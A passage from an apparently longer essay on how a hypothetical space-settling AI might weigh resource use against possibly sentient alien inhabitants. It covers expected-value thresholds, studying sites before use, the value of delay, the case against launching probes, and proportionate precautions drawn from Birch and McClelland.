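**Using only the uninhabited parts** of a system lowers R slightly and can remove most of H. This fails if the thing being protected depends on the rest of the system, or if the AI needs the moon or planet where that thing lives. The other parts may also be inhabited. An AI that finds something on a moon will search that moon closely, but it may take apart the comets after only a brief search.

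**Making only reversible changes** could mean surrounding the star with movable collectors but leaving every planet intact. This limits H to the harm done before the AI notices its mistake. The AI may also lose most of R if it can't build a planet-sized computer without dismantling a planet. Even reversible changes may permanently harm the inhabitants, since moving the collectors after a century would not revive creatures that died without sunlight.

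**Preserving a record or a sample** takes very few resources. Running all ten billion natives as digital minds, at 40 watts each, would use about one part in 10¹⁵ of the star's output. Whether this reduces H depends on whether a copy of a native is conscious and is the same person as the original. If the AI gives a 50% chance that both are true, half of H remains, and the threshold rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. A living sample of 10,000 natives might preserve their species, which would matter a great deal to someone who values the variety of life, but 99.9999% of the population would still die.

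An AI that doesn't know whether something has a mind probably also doesn't know which of its features to record. Still, the record might later show that the thing was sentient. That would be too late for most of the inhabitants, but it could save others like them elsewhere.

**Choosing a mindless substitute** reduces R to the efficiency the AI loses by not using alien minds as workers. This does not help when the AI wants the site for its matter or energy, because a substitute would have no work to do.

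### Studying the find first

The AI could also postpone the decision and gather evidence that would raise or lower p. In the case with R = 1 and H = 1,000, suppose p is 1%. Using the moon has an expected value of −9, so an AI that has to decide now leaves it alone and gets 0. If it could first do a study that was always right, it would have a 99% chance of finding the moon empty and using it, for an expected value of 0.99. Waiting 1,000 years for the study would reduce R by only about a five-millionth.

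If p is 0.05%, an AI that must decide immediately goes ahead, with an expected value of 0.5. The perfect study raises that to almost 1 by preventing the rare disaster. The closer p is to the threshold, the more the information is worth. But because waiting loses so little value, 1,000 years of perfect study would be worthwhile for any p above about one in five billion.

Real studies make mistakes. Suppose p is 1% again, and the study wrongly flags 1% of empty moons as inhabited and misses 1% of inhabited ones. The expected value is still about 0.88. But if the study misses 10% of inhabited moons, a finding that nobody is there leaves p at 0.102%, just above the threshold. The AI should then protect the moon whatever the study finds, so there is no reason to run it.

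A longer study won't help if the instruments can't detect the inhabitants' kind of mind. Studying the inhabitants can also harm them if the AI looks for pain by damaging them or simulating them in detail.

Waiting makes sense because the AI can reverse protection but not destruction. Keeping a choice open for someone who may know more also has value in itself. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this option value in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*.

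### How long should it wait?

Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. The same reasoning applies to a certain loss of 1%. If the systems would last a billion years, permanently reserving 1% of them for nobody's benefit loses as much as delaying the use of all of them by 10 million years. So if a shorter study of the whole problem would prevent this mistake, the AI should wait for its results.

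This comparison leaves out the galaxies that move out of reach while the AI waits. At Ord's rate of about one part in five billion a year, that loss is 0.2% over 10 million years, which would bring the total loss to 1.2% if the AI also stopped expanding.

The table shows the longest delay worth accepting to avoid permanently reserving 1% of systems by mistake. The last row assumes the AI can store a star's energy and use it slowly.

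| How long the resources would last | If the AI keeps expanding while it waits | If it stops expanding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 8.3 million years |
| 5 billion years | 50 million years | 25 million years |
| 100 billion years | 1 billion years | 48 million years |

The correction is small when resources run out quickly, but it dominates when they last. It matters much less for the Virgo Supercluster, the region in Bostrom's example. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), cosmic expansion will probably fully separate our local group of galaxies from the rest of the supercluster in about 100 billion years. A study lasting 10 million years would end long before then.

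Waiting could even increase what the AI gets from a star. In the same paper, Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic suggest that advanced civilisations may be dormant until the universe is colder and computation takes less energy. The physics is disputed, and an AI that waited would have to keep its stars from burning their fuel in the meantime. If the idea is right, however, the AI might lose nothing by protecting a doubtful site for a very long time.

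The AI could wait only at the systems its test flags. Suppose that the test flags 1% of systems, all of them wrongly, and the AI studies each one for 10,000 years while using the other 99%. It would lose one ten-millionth of the total, 100,000 times less than if it reserved the flagged systems permanently.

Delay is less attractive on a person-affecting view. Bostrom notes that people alive now benefit from settlement only if they survive long enough to see it, so someone with this view has to balance safety against speed. If they would die while the AI waited, they could lose their whole share to a delay that loses 1% of the future on the total view. But if they can already live as long as their star, they too would lose little by waiting.

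### Expanding first and deciding later

The right-hand column of the table applies only if the AI stops expanding, and according to one argument, it doesn't need to stop. In this argument, two civilisations start near each other. One wants to fill the stars with happy people, and the other only wants to spread. The first can compete with the second, even though the second devotes no resources to happiness, by expanding at nearly full speed and creating good lives once there is nowhere left to go.

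The first civilisation's probes have to carry instructions for what to do later. These might add only a billionth to the information on board, or less if they just tell the probe to obey later orders. If that slowed each probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling 10 billion light years. The expansion of space limits how far anyone can go, so this delay doesn't matter in our universe, though it eventually would in an endless one.

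An AI unsure about moral status could use the same strategy. It would send a probe to every system, take only the material needed to launch more probes, and decide about the moons later. By Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate, launches take so little energy that the first stage would use up very little material.

Competition could make the AI use up much more. A rival that cared only about spreading might burn whole star systems to make its probes slightly faster. On this argument, the patient civilisation would do the same at first, wherever the extra speed secured enough resources to be worth it. Those early systems could be inhabited, and the AI would burn them before studying them. To prevent this, the rule that protects doubtful sites has to apply from the first launch.

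The AI also can't count on everyone deciding together later. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) finds that if a civilisation expands between galaxies at more than 26% of the speed of light, signals from most of the volume it eventually occupies will never reach the home galaxy. Even a probe travelling at close to the speed of light can report back only from within about 8.25 billion light years, which is half the distance it could travel and covers an eighth of the volume. Beyond that point, the AI's copies have to judge what they find on their own, and a copy that discovers a flaw in the policy can't report it home.

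#### The case for not starting

Launching probes closes off an important choice, because after a certain point nobody can call them back. This is a problem for the strategy of expanding first, which assumes that launching keeps the important choices open. In *The Case Against The Stars*, a 2026 book written during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, Peppiatt argues that we should not begin irreversible settlement until someone has demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering.

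The argument rests on the general principle that we ought not to do something now if it is effectively irreversible, carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe that we can't reliably prevent, and could wait without giving up comparable benefits. In an online reply to a reader, Caleb Peppiatt lists examples of irreversible processes: self-replicating probes, microbes sent to seed other star systems, and independent colonies that could expand further. He thinks settlement within the Solar System may be easier to govern.

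The principle also covers the smaller decision of whether to dismantle a moon, where it clearly favours waiting. It favours delaying the launch only if waiting forgoes nothing comparable. If humanity has no rivals, it would lose about a five-millionth of the galaxies within reach by waiting 1,000 years, a small loss in exchange for better safeguards. If someone less careful is about to launch, humanity could lose nearly everything by waiting, and the delay might not spare the aliens either.

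It is also difficult to set a standard of proof. Before launch, the makers could test whether the AI recognises pain in animals, but not whether it recognises pain in beings that nobody has met. If the safeguards must include the second test, no work on Earth can complete them, and a temporary pause becomes a permanent ban. The makers could instead require the AI to leave every doubtful site alone until it had studied more such sites. This safeguard doesn't depend on the AI recognising minds correctly the first time.

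### Who makes the later decision?

Waiting helps only if later decision-makers choose better than we would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider this in a different context. They ask whether one reason to want humanity to survive is that our descendants could choose not to settle space if settlement would be bad. Our descendants would need better values, a better understanding of the consequences, or more willingness to act on moral reasons to decide better than us. They would hold back only if they met a high enough standard in all three and were coordinated enough to stop anyone from going ahead alone.

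The case for preserving the option not to settle space is weaker where that option is most needed. Most of the expected harm comes from futures under indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't use it. Descendants wise and unselfish enough to use it would probably settle space fairly well anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the option value "small" in their abstract and "fairly moderate" in their conclusion. When they modelled a future whose value had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option added 0.07.

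The same problem affects a protected moon. Postponing the decision lets a careful AI use what it learns, but if its values drift or another agent takes over, the delay only gains the inhabitants some time. Suppose again that p is 1%, R = 1 and H = 1,000. A careful decision-maker would act on a perfect study, for an expected value of 0.99, while an indifferent one would use the moon regardless, for an expected value of −9. If the chance of an indifferent decision-maker is more than about 10%, leaving the choice open has a negative expected value, and the AI would do better to make the protection permanent, if it can bind its successors.

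A temporary reservation can also go wrong by becoming permanent. No study can prove that a moon is empty, so a cautious administrator can always ask for another thousand years. People may come to value the reserve for its own sake, and nobody loses anything visible by keeping it. If a reservation meant to last 1,000 years has just a 1% chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss from that chance is 50,000 times the loss from the delay itself.

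The AI could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what evidence it would need to release a site. A fixed end date is simpler, but the AI would then release the site even if it had learned nothing from the study.

### Proportionate precautions

The discussion of these options so far has used exact numbers for p, R and H, which the AI wouldn't have. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch 2024) proposes a way to choose precautions without agreeing on such numbers. It starts by sorting systems according to the evidence about them. A system is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to show what might harm the system and how to prevent it. A system that falls short is an "investigation priority" if further research could plausibly make it a candidate and our activities affect it in ways that might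 then call for precautions. Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates, and spiders and nematode worms as investigation priorities.

The thing under the ice is probably an investigation priority at first. The AI may suspect that the thing feels something without knowing what would hurt it. In that case the AI can't design a specific precaution, so it can only keep away and find out more.

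For sentience candidates, Birch proposes four tests of whether a precaution is proportionate:

- It must be permissible in principle, which rules out anything that violates an absolute human right, such as freedom from torture.
- It must be adequate, which means reducing the risk to an acceptable level or, if that is impossible, as far as any permissible option can.
- It must be reasonably necessary, imposing no costs beyond those needed to be adequate.
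- It must be consistent with how we treat other risks, including any new ones the precaution creates.

Birch illustrates the third test with the European Union's 2018 ban on three pesticides linked to the collapse of bee colonies. The EU could have banned every pesticide of that type, but regulators thought this excessive for the specific threat. In the star system, abandoning the whole system would fail this test if sparing only the moon and its source of heat reduced the risk enough. When both action and inaction carry terrible risks, Birch recommends looking for a "Goldilocks response" that is proportionate to both, and careful partial use is a natural candidate.

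The second test leaves open how much risk is acceptable. Birch rejects any universal figure as arbitrary and wants a panel of citizens to decide each case. He allows that someone without the time or resources for a panel can at least ask whether they could justify their decision to one, but he calls this a poor substitute. It would be especially poor here, because the AI would be imagining a human panel, while the inhabitants would bear the risk.

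### Could a test for valence work on aliens?

McClelland thinks his objection about margins of error still applies, though he notes that Birch avoids putting a number on how high a chance must be before ignoring it is irresponsible. McClelland doubts that further research will narrow these margins much, because consciousness resists scientific explanation.

McClelland's objection is most damaging when the AI has only two options and the choice between them depends on a single threshold. In the example at the start of this section, sparing the planet was best over a range of probabilities in which the highest was about 20,000 times the lowest. Even an estimate with a very large margin of error may fall entirely within that range. The objection remains serious where no good compromise exists, for instance when the find occupies the only large planet.

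McClelland's alternative is to test for valence instead of consciousness. Some philosophers doubt that a feeling can exist unfelt, but he replies that the test only has to look for states that would feel good or bad if they were conscious. Because the test can only rule systems out, it doesn't settle which ones to protect. If we protected everything with valenced states, we might protect more insentient machines than before, because we would have stopped asking how likely they are to be conscious. If we asked that as well, we would face the original uncertainty again.

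He describes several studies that look for evidence of valence in language models. Some have tested whether models give up other goals to avoid states that the researchers describe as painful, and others have looked at which conversations models choose to leave. A model might do such things only because it has learned from human writing how creatures with feelings behave. We could at least rule out copying from humans in an alien animal that gave up food to avoid something harmless, and gave up less when it was starving.

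Other problems would be worse with aliens. We know which cells colour vision requires, but not what valence requires in every possible body. In animals, feelings such as joy and anger involve the body, and McClelland asks whether a system without a body could have them. The AI could also miss unfamiliar signs if it looked only for familiar ones. If the thing under the ice takes 10,000 years to respond to an injury, a study lasting 1,000 years would record no response.

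The AI could use the site after a negative result only if the test were extremely reliable. Suppose the AI starts with a 50% chance that the thing has valenced states and a 50% chance that, if it has them, it is conscious. If the test misses alien valence one time in five, a negative result still leaves an 8% chance of sentience, which is 80 times the threshold of 0.1%. To get below the threshold, the test could miss no more than about one case in 500. The AI couldn't know the test's miss rate that precisely unless it had already studied many alien minds.

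McClelland himself uses the test mainly to decide what to build, and argues that we should avoid creating AI with valenced states. This advice, like Danaher's, doesn't help with natives who already exist. But the AI can avoid running copies of them, and it can check the designs of its own machines, which it understands far better than anything under the ice. Its machines would be less capable if advanced ones need valenced states to work well, though McClelland thinks it is up to critics to show that they do.
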